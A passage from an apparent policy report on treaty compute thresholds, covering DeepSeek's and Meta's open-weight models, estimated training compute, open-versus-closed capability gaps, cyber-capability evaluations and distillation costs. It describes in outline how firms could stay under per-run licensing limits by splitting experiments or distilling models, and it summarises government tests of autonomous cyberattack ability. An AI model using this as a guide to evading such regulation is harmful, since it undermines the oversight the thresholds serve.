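The licensing thresholds in the three draft regimes apply to individual runs rather than to a whole research program. A firm could therefore use many times the threshold amount of computing on small experiments without any one of them exceeding it, although the MIRI draft would require approval for the larger ones. A firm that could not legally make its final run any bigger would have good reason to spend the money on more experiments instead.

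### From V3.2 to V4.1

DeepSeek kept the V3 design for more than a year. V3.1, V3.2 and two versions of R1 all used it, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. An experimental version of V3.2 introduced sparse attention, in which a scoring step that takes little computing selects a limited number of earlier tokens for the model to attend to. Sparse attention let DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half. DeepSeek (2026) reports gold-medal performance by V3.2 and a specialized variant in the 2025 international olympiads in mathematics and informatics. DeepSeek thus improved its models considerably even though it could not increase their active parameters.

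By late April 2026 DeepSeek had published preview versions of V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash, two models with a new architecture. The official V4-Pro followed on August 13, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Releases Official V4 Pro Model as it Steps Up Expansion* (2026). On September 10 the company released V4.1-Flash and began to phase out V4-Pro, pending a V4.1-Pro.

The estimates below use the same formula as before and cover only pre-training.

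| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Standing against closed models, by DeepSeek's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| V4-Flash | April 2026 (preview) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | Comparable to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro in reasoning |
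| V4-Pro | April 2026 (preview) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | Three to six months behind the best in reasoning |
| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 | Level with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on some agent tasks, behind on the hardest |

V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion parameters to read a user's text and 16 billion to write its reply. The table assumes training uses all 16 billion, since the model has to predict every token during training. V4-Pro's training compute of 9.7 × 10^24 operations is 3% below a threshold of 10^25, and it could well exceed that threshold if post-training were included.

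Post-training has also become more elaborate. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, then trained one model to reproduce all their abilities. The combined model writes its own answers and is trained to match the probabilities that the specialists assign to each token. V4.1-Flash had more than 40 such specialists (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). A regulator would have to decide whether to count this as one training run or several dozen.

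The newer models also needed less computing for a given level of ability. Before post-training, V4.1-Flash roughly matched V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding on DeepSeek's tests, with less than half the estimated compute. Unlike V4-Pro, it also trained on images. DeepSeek attributes the efficiency gain to better data as well as the new design.

Recall of facts seems to depend more on size. On one factual test, the V4-Pro base model scored 55.2 and V4-Flash scored 30.1, barely above V3.2's 28.3. Search tools can make up for some of a smaller model's weaker recall. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, V4.1-Flash scored 36.8% without tools, compared with 56.3% for Opus 5. With tools, V4.1-Flash scored 63.9% and Opus 5 scored 63.6%.

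DeepSeek overstates how close V4.1-Flash came to the frontier. It claims that the model matches closed frontier models on the vast majority of benchmarks, but V4.1-Flash beat Opus 5 on only five of the 15 benchmarks for which DeepSeek lists scores for both. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, V4.1-Flash scored 90.6% and Opus 5 scored 89.1%, but differences in ability are hard to see on this older test because every strong model nearly completes it. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, V4.1-Flash scored 31.2%, against 51.8% for Opus 5 and 39.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

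Outside tests also show a gap. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a set of simulated environments for testing AI agents on scientific discovery, includes a pilot comparison of V4.1-Flash with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol. At maximum effort, V4.1-Flash solved 57 of 84 difficult tasks and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 71, though the comparison is rough because the two models ran under different software. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, judged that early outside tests supported a claim of good value for money, but not of a clear lead in ability. Outside peak hours, DeepSeek charged 60 cents per million output tokens.

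### Where an excluded firm would differ

An excluded firm could use DeepSeek's methods, but it might not be able to train at the same scale. V3 used about three times the 10^24 limit. To comply, DeepSeek could have cut either the training data from 14.8 trillion tokens to 4.5 trillion or the active parameters from 37 billion to 11 billion. Either cut would probably have produced a weaker model. The V4 and V4.1 models also exceed the limit, even V4-Flash, which needed the least computing.

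DeepSeek also chose the size of its training runs and could increase it. V4-Pro used about three times as much pre-training compute as V3, and DeepSeek describes V4.1-Flash as the smallest model in a new family that it intends to scale up. A firm barred from frontier training that had reached its compute limit could still get more from the same computing, but it could not increase the size of its runs.

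DeepSeek also began R1 knowing that a reasoning model was possible, because OpenAI had already released o1. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, since one laboratory's success shows others that the effort is worthwhile. Several laboratories produced reasoning models within months of o1. If a joint project sold its best models, its customers would learn what was possible in the same way. MAGIC, however, would vet its discoveries before sharing them, and if it also kept its strongest models private, outsiders might not know which ideas to pursue.

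It is less clear how much DeepSeek depended on OpenAI's models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI, though V3's web data would have included some AI-written text. Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed the Nature paper, could not rule out copying but thought other laboratories' replications had shown it was unnecessary.

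The most important difference between DeepSeek and a firm held to 10^24 FLOP may be the size of the compute gap. If the estimate for o1 is right, R1 used about a tenth as much training compute. Epoch AI doubts that efficiency alone can fully overcome even a tenfold disadvantage, partly because richer laboratories can copy the methods that poorer ones publish. The restricted firm would face a much larger gap, since the biggest runs of 2025 probably used several hundred times its limit, and a joint project could use more. DeepSeek's record is little evidence of whether good methods could compensate for a disadvantage of that size.

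DeepSeek was also free to do the research that made its models cheap. Under the MIRI draft's research restrictions, officials could well prohibit work on new mixture-of-experts designs or 8-bit training. If they did, a company in DeepSeek's position could not publish a report like the one on V3, and other firms could not learn from it.

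## Llama: why a large firm published its models and then stopped

Methods like DeepSeek's let a firm train a strong model with limited computing power, but someone still has to pay for a product that anyone may copy. From 2023 to 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, paid for the best-known open-weight models, the Llama series. No treaty limited its training, and it had more computing power than almost any other company. In April 2026 it kept its new flagship model closed. It has since resumed publishing weights, though not those of its best models.

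### From Llama 2 to Muse Spark

Meta released the first Llama models in February 2023 and Llama 2 that July. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, would just have fit under a limit of 10^24 FLOP. It was well behind the closed models of the day. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compared models from the period on four tests, covering school mathematics, short programs, trivia and general knowledge. It set the best result at 100 and averaged the four scores. Llama 2-70B got 39.9, against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then used in the free version of ChatGPT.

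Llama 3.1 405B followed in July 2024. Meta used about 47 times as much computing, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model scored 86 on the same scale, compared with 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that month that he expected Llama models to be the most advanced in the industry starting the following year.

Llama 4 came out in April 2025 to a poor reception. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Meta later admitted it had raised the published scores by testing versions that it had fine-tuned for particular tasks and never released. A former Meta executive quoted in Fortune (2026) denied a further accusation that the company had trained the model on test questions.

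Meta had also announced Llama 4 Behemoth, a much larger model with 288 billion active parameters, while still training it. By the standard formula, training it on 30 trillion tokens, roughly the amount of data Meta described, would take about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta never released it, and Epoch AI mentions reports that the company discussed dropping it in favor of a closed model.

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang in charge of AI at Meta. It also hired researchers from its rivals, with pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars. The new team's first model, Muse Spark, appeared in April 2026. People could use it in Meta's apps, but only selected partners could build on it. Kahn pointed out that this made it less open than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Muse Spark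 was competitive but did not lead, scoring 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, the test of graduate-level science, compared with 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### What Meta has published since

On the day of the launch, Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). The first, Muse Glimmer, came out in August 2026. It has 30 billion parameters and runs on a single consumer graphics card. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reports that Meta chose the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model.

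*Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta distilled Glimmer from the closed model Muse Spark, meaning it trained Glimmer on the stronger model's outputs. An excluded firm could do the same only if it had a strong enough legal model of its own, or if the joint project let customers train on its outputs.

Meta also said in August that it would open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). It released the weights on October 15 as Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, and a license with limited commercial terms, under which many developers pay nothing. Training a model with 42 billion active parameters takes 10^24 FLOP for 4 trillion tokens and 10^25 for 40 trillion. DeepSeek trained its recent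 models on 32 trillion to 45 trillion tokens. Muse Spark Open's training therefore almost certainly exceeded a 10^24 limit, but probably used only about 1% of the compute that the 10^27 threshold would allow.

By then Meta had newer and better models than the one it gave away. According to Nolan, Muse Spark 1.2 was its most advanced model on the market in August. Three days before publishing the weights, Meta launched Muse Wonder, which customers can use only through Meta's services. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) also mentions a Muse Spark 1.3.

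### Ten times the computing for a weaker model

DeepSeek released V3 five months after Llama 3.1 405B and trained it with less than a tenth as much compute. The two models trained on similar numbers of tokens, about 15.6 trillion for Llama (its estimated training compute divided by 6 × 405 billion) and 14.8 trillion for V3. Almost all of the difference therefore comes from the number of parameters each model uses per token. Llama uses all 405 billion, while V3, a mixture-of-experts model, uses 37 billion.

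The scores below come from DeepSeek's own tests in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Stage | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-High | Reading comprehension | Base model | 56.8 | 51.3 |
| NaturalQuestions | Recalling facts | Base model | 41.5 | 40.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder academic questions | Base model | 52.8 | 64.4 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | Base model | 49.0 | 61.6 |
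| HumanEval | Short programs | Base model | 54.9 | 65.2 |
| MMLU | General academic knowledge | After post-training | 88.6 | 88.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | After post-training | 51.1 | 59.1 |
| SimpleQA | Recalling facts | After post-training | 17.1 | 24.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | After post-training | 24.5 | 42.0 |

After post-training, V3 was ahead of Llama on 21 of the 22 benchmarks in the report and a tenth of a point behind on the other. Some of that lead came from training V3 on reasoning examples from an early R1-series model. The gap was smaller between the base models, which are a fairer test of what the extra computing achieved. V3 was clearly ahead on 20 of 32 benchmarks and Llama on about half a dozen, with the rest roughly tied. DeepSeek had an interest in the outcome, but Cloutier and colleagues, who ran most of their tests themselves,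 also scored V3 higher, at 94.1 to Llama's 86.

A limit of 10^25 FLOP would therefore have banned the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. The comparison is slightly unfair to FLOP limits, because V3 came later and DeepSeek had newer methods. A company using the same methods will usually get a better model from a larger run. But a treaty would apply one number to companies with very different methods, for years at a time. Meta's own methods changed a great deal within a year. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) fitted trends to a series of small models and estimated that reaching a given level of ability took less than a tenth of the computing that Llama 4 Maverick, the main released version of Llama 4, had required.

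Benchmarks may also miss some of what a larger model can do. Meta compared Muse Spark 1.3 with Muse Wonder Full, the stronger version of Muse Wonder, on tasks it had focused on in post-training and on tasks it hadn't. At equal scores on the first group, Wonder Full did better on the second, which Meta attributes to Wonder Full's larger base model. This is weak evidence, since Meta was selling the larger model and the two may differ in more than size. If Meta is right, an excluded firm's model could match a larger one on popular tests and still be worse at unusual work.

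### Why give a model away

Zuckerberg explained the policy in a July 2024 open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that open models let customers keep private data on their own machines, adapt the model to their needs and avoid depending on one supplier. He also expected open models to be safer, because more people could examine them, and to spread the benefits of AI more widely.

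Other reasons concerned Meta itself. Its business wasn't selling access to models, so publishing Llama would not undercut its revenue. Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for the iPhone, and Zuckerberg didn't want another company's closed AI to put Meta in the same position. He also wrote that Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing its designs for servers and data centers, because suppliers had adopted them as standard.

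Economists call two products complements if people want more of one when the other gets cheaper. AI models are a complement to Meta's advertising business. Cheaper models make it less expensive to produce posts, run assistants and match advertisements to users, and Meta earns money from the extra activity. A firm in this position gains from publishing a model when

savings on its own AI + extra sales of its other products > lost sales of model access + cost of helping rivals.

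If a company spends $10 billion a year running AI in its products, and outside developers find a way to run its published model 2% more cheaply, the company would save $200 million a year, about the rental cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run. A start-up that spends $10 million a year would save only $200,000 from the same discovery, and it would have given away its only product.

Meta used its license to limit the help it gave rivals. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission to use Llama. Fortune (2025) notes that many people said the models were not strictly open source.

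Skeptics gave a less flattering explanation in The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024), arguing that Meta had come late to AI and wanted to open up the field by giving away a powerful model. The two explanations are compatible, because a company that is behind has few sales to lose and a free model forces the leaders to lower their prices.

### Why Meta stopped

In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety risks, so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (*Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*).

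Commercial explanations fit the later events better. Jewish World Review's *Zuckerberg AI* reports that Meta began to favor proprietary models that it could charge for. The Next Web (2026) interpreted the closed release of Muse Spark as a way to keep new designs from rivals while Meta tried to catch up. Once Meta wanted to sell access, publishing its best model would have cost it sales and helped competitors.

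Publishing had also become less useful to Meta. The savings depend on outsiders choosing to work on the published model, and fewer were choosing Llama. Lambert (2026) recalls in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that researchers in the United States and China used to experiment on Llama but now usually use Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Meta had also committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing infrastructure, which would be hard to recover through cheaper advertising.

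Safety may still have played some part. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training before publishing it and checked it against the company's framework for severe risks. But Meta published the weights only six months after releasing Muse Spark as a closed model, so safety was probably not its main reason for keeping them closed.

When Meta returned to open weights in August 2026, Zuckerberg's arguments were more political. In a 6,500-word essay, he warned against letting a few companies or governments control advanced AI and called for American open models to be the best in the world. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reports that he also defended distillation, a technique the Trump administration had promised to stop Chinese companies from using on American models. Nolan suggested that Meta was trying to reassure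 investors and regain momentum after its models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

Epoch AI thinks it may be even harder to predict which companies will publish their weights than how much computing power they will have. Meta had nearly every advantage that a firm barred from frontier training would lack, but it still changed its policy twice in about two years.

### Who pays for open-weight models now

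Customers already pay a great deal to use open-weight models, but much of the money goes to the companies that host them. One such company, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That was twice as many as OpenAI was handling for outside developers at the end of March. If licenses required Fireworks to pay model developers one cent per million tokens, the developers would together receive $400,000 a day, or $146 million a year. This would cover the rent for about 70 training runs of 10^24 FLOP, but not for one run of 10^26.

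Developers can also sell access to their own models, but at low prices, such as the 60 cents per million output tokens that DeepSeek charges for V4.1-Flash. Meta charges $20 per million for Muse Wonder, according to SnipVote's *Meta releases its first frontier model, Muse Wonder* (2026). At DeepSeek's price, a developer would have to sell 3.4 trillion output tokens to cover the rent for a 10^24 run and 342 trillion for a 10^26 run, even if producing them cost nothing. At Meta's price, about 10 trillion would cover the larger run.

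The best closed models earn far more. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added over $65 billion in annualized revenue since it made its coding agent generally available in May 2025.

Cloud companies have a different reason to publish models, since they can charge for the computers that run them. Amazon released the weights of a model called Ergo on December 1, 2026, and presented it as an American alternative to Chinese models. If a customer switches from a rival's closed service to Ergo on Amazon's servers, Amazon earns money from the servers even if it charges nothing for the model.

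A cloud company can also profit from open models without training any. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Muse Spark Open through their clouds. Hardware makers benefit too. Meta adapted the model to run on two linked Apple desktop computers, which gives some of the model's users a reason to buy them.

Start-ups without another large business depend on investors to cover years of losses. Epoch AI says research costs are the main reason that AI companies are not yet profitable. Most open-weight developers have poor prospects. Lambert counts only four substantial sellers of closed models but describes the open market as brutally competitive, with nearly all users choosing a few successful models. He expects many small and medium-sized developers to move into a niche or find a different business plan. Investors who back them anyway may be hoping for a business like Anthropic's.

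Governments are another possible source of money. Lambert expects every wealthy country to want some AI of its own, for influence and national security, and thinks most can start only with open models. Mistral, a company in Paris, is well placed to meet this demand. It has published model weights since 2023, recently including those of Large 4. Mistral has no advertising business to pay for its models, but it can offer European governments and companies a large model that they can run on their own machines and that no American or Chinese supplier can withdraw.

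### What an excluded firm would keep

Cloud profits would be the most dependable source of money for an excluded firm. Amazon needs Ergo only to be good enough to bring in customers, not to be the best model. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, server rentals could pay for a model even if its research budget were far larger than the cost of its final training run. This would not hold if the regime also restricted chips, because a cloud company short of chips could rent out everything it had anyway.

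Meta would probably keep spending advertising money on models too, but less of it. The joint project would be the only supplier of the strongest models, and Zuckerberg wanted to avoid that kind of dependence in 2024. But much of Meta's current spending is aimed at the frontier. Meta described Muse Spark as the first step on a "scaling ladder," in which it tests its methods on smaller models before training larger ones. Muse Spark Open is therefore partly a by-product of the effort to build larger models. If a treaty banned those, Meta would have much less reason to pay for the smaller ones.

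Government funding would depend on whether a country belonged to the joint project. A member might see little need for a national developer, while a non-member would have more reason to support one but might be unable to buy the chips. Developers could still earn money from hosting fees and sales of access. That income could pay for a modest developer training at 10^24 FLOP, but could not easily support one that wanted to train at 10^26.

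Investors would be the first to leave under a low limit, because start-ups would lose the chance to overtake the leaders. A threshold of 10^27 FLOP would deter them less, since a start-up could grow for years before reaching it. Under either limit, some investors would still back a firm with a profitable specialty, but that firm would have a reason to keep its weights private. Meta can give away its previous model because it has a newer one to sell. A start-up held to a fixed amount of computing would improve its models more slowly, so its best legal model might remain its main product for a long time.

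## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

By December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed model on sale, by one common measure. Estimates from the previous 14 months range from about two months to about ten, depending on what researchers tested and how they counted. All these figures come from a market where open-weight developers can train models as large as they can afford. Firms barred from frontier training could not do that, and a joint project might also deny them its research and its models' outputs.

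### How to count a gap in months

The usual method takes an open-weight model's score on a test or index and looks for the first closed model that did as well:

gap = date of comparison − date when a closed model first reached that score.

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scores 151.6, below the 153.5 of Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025. Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind closed models at release.

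The gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October 23 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Counting from that date would make the initial gap 52 days.

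This kind of backward-looking gap can differ from the time open-weight developers will need to match today's best closed model. Suppose the best closed model scores 100 in January, 110 in April and 140 in July, and the best open-weight model scores 110 in July. The gap is three months, but if open-weight models gain 10 points every three months, they will need another nine months to reach 140. The two figures are equal only if open-weight models follow the closed models' path at the same speed. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a real example from June 2026. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI), scored 51 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model had already reached 60.

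Researchers also measure the gap in points on a single date. If closed models start improving faster, the same gap in points equals fewer months of progress, so open-weight models could appear to catch up in months without gaining any points on the leaders. On the ECI, the best closed score rose by about 9 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. It then rose by about 15 in less than seven months, reaching the 174 that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported for Claude Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief*. An 8-point gap equalled about seven months of progress at the earlier speed and about three and a half at the later one.

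### General ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, or 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 90% confidence interval was 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap had varied widely, and for a while in 2024 Llama 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time.

In a May 2026 update, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight and closed models on each day from January 1 to May 28. The average gap was four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap was half a month longer than in the earlier estimate, a change well within the margin of error.

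The size of the gap depends on how Epoch AI treats near-ties. An ECI score is an estimate, and the plausible range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. Epoch AI therefore drew many random samples from its benchmark results and recalculated every model's score for each sample. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat an older closed model in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is generous because a model that is probably worse can still pass. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the gap grew from four months to six.

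Raschka made no allowance for near-ties and used a different index, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Artificial Analysis's better-known Intelligence Index changes its tests between versions, so models released years apart are harder to compare.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Days behind at publication |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
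| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

These figures show no steady trend, and they depend heavily on the method. Llama 3.1 405B is 71 days behind here but level with the frontier in Epoch AI's analysis. The gap also differs greatly between countries. On December 3, the best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro.

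Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compared models by the length of tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people, using data from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. It estimates that open-weight models match closed ones after about 4.4 months, by which time closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. Mozilla describes its calculation as simplified, but the result is close to Epoch AI's.

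### Cyberattacks and other specific skills

Governments watch the gap in cyber ability closely because it is the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a model with today's best hacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

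AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a long attack without help. It built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for cyberattacks. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few such networks.

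The overall estimated lag of four to seven months was shorter than the six to ten months AISI had measured for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025. The open-weight models were also cheaper, with a long attack run costing an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.5. AISI had not tuned its setup for the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated their capabilities.

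The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyberattacks when it came out, but found it significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Z.ai released its successor, GLM-5.3, in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so their results do not show that the gap widened between July and October. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

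### Why the estimates differ

Much of the variation in the gap comes from whether a benchmark's questions are public. Public questions can end up in the training data, or a developer can keep adjusting a model until it does well on them. Open-weight developers seem to do more of this than closed ones. Across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models in spring 2026 were roughly four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. For each benchmark, the gap was the time between the first closed model to pass a certain score and the first open-weight model to do so.

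The gap measured on private tests may be somewhat too large. Testers who want to keep their questions from a Chinese developer usually run its model on another company's servers, and a faulty setup there can lower the model's score. But private tests are probably better for predicting performance on new kinds of work, because a customer's problems, like private test questions, are not in anyone's training data.

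Open-weight developers have also concentrated on some skills more than others. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* charted the lag on 18 measures and found that the average, just under five months, had barely changed over time. But the lag in coding had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, while most of the others had grown moderately.

Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 led a ranking of models that build websites but was 92 Elo points behind Claude Fable 5 on a test of professional work. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and a 92-point lead means that judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. The closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% on finding several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 41%.

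A developer can make the gap look smaller by choosing its own benchmarks. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 tests, and the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Artificial Analysis ran its own tests and placed Kimi K3 below GPT-5.6 Sol.

Independent indexes also give different results. On the index Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about level with Claude Fable 5.1. On the company's Intelligence Index, Willison reported, it scored 55 to Fable 5.1's 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher. On that index, Kimi's gap would therefore start at the release of Opus 5.5 instead of Fable 5.1.

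None of these indexes includes models that companies withhold from the public. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave it only to selected users. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. If only publicly available models were compared, the gap would be measured from the later date when a similar closed model reached the public, so it would appear shorter. This error could become much larger if a joint project withheld its best models for long periods.

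### What a tenfold disadvantage in computing does

Today's gap already reflects unequal access to computing. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, where most leading open-weight developers are based. In April 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing could keep up by using it better. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

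Ho argues that a company with less computing power can catch up only through something that helps it more than it helps the leaders. If a new method doubles the efficiency of every company's training, a tenfold gap in computing power stays tenfold.

A company with less computing power might narrow the gap through its own inventions. Its training runs are small, so it loses less when an unusual design fails, and DeepSeek developed its compressed attention while short of computing power. But testing designs also takes computing power, and companies with more of it can test more designs. Some inventions also save more in larger runs, and Ho gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Google and OpenAI, which both have plenty of computing power, made most of the biggest advances, including the Transformer-based language model and the reasoning model.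 Ho therefore thinks the leaders are more likely to innovate faster than rivals with less computing power.

Copying a method is quicker than inventing one. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, it revealed only the outlines of the design. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a system that scored 80.3% in a standard contest, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%, using perhaps half the computing. But the leaders can copy too. Even a company that learned a rival's method on the day of release would have to train a model with it, which Ho supposes might take three months.

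That delay could account for most of a four-month gap. It would be shorter for an excluded firm with plenty of chips and a low limit on training. Ten thousand H100s can do 10^24 operations in about three days, so a firm limited to that amount could try a new method at full scale almost immediately.

### What distillation adds

Ho finds distillation the most convincing way for poorer companies to keep up, because they can benefit from a stronger model without paying to develop it. A developer without access to the stronger model's probabilities for each token has to train only on the text that model generates.

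DeepSeek tried this with R1 and several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. It trained the smaller models on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens by Ho's estimate.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
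| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored almost as high as R1 on MATH but more than 22 points lower on GPQA Diamond. Ho calculates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given score severalfold on GPQA Diamond and at least a hundredfold on MATH. The MATH figure is weak evidence of general ability, since a model can learn a narrow skill with far less compute than a broad one.

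Evidence on broader ability is thinner. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but its developers also used methods other than distillation. GPT-5 probably has several times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, yet people who compared their answers chose GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge. Ho guesses that distillation reduces the computing a developer needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Ho expects the poorer companies to fall short of the frontier but acknowledges that the data are limited.

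A limit on training would hardly restrict distillation. By the standard formula, training a 32-billion-parameter model on one pass over 4 billion tokens takes 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9), or about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP. An H100 could do that in about 530 hours, for about $1,600 in rental fees. Even the MIRI draft requires no permission for training runs below 10^22 FLOP.

The stronger model's answers would cost more than the training. Meta charges $20 per million output tokens for Muse Wonder, so 4 billion tokens would cost $80,000. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Ho estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. At Meta's price, those tokens would cost up to $2 million, about as much as a training run of 10^24 FLOP.

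Distillation has limits that more spending doesn't remove. Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities. Reasoning models also usually need reinforcement learning on their own attempts, so a firm has to build practice tasks and run that training itself.

### What exclusion would change

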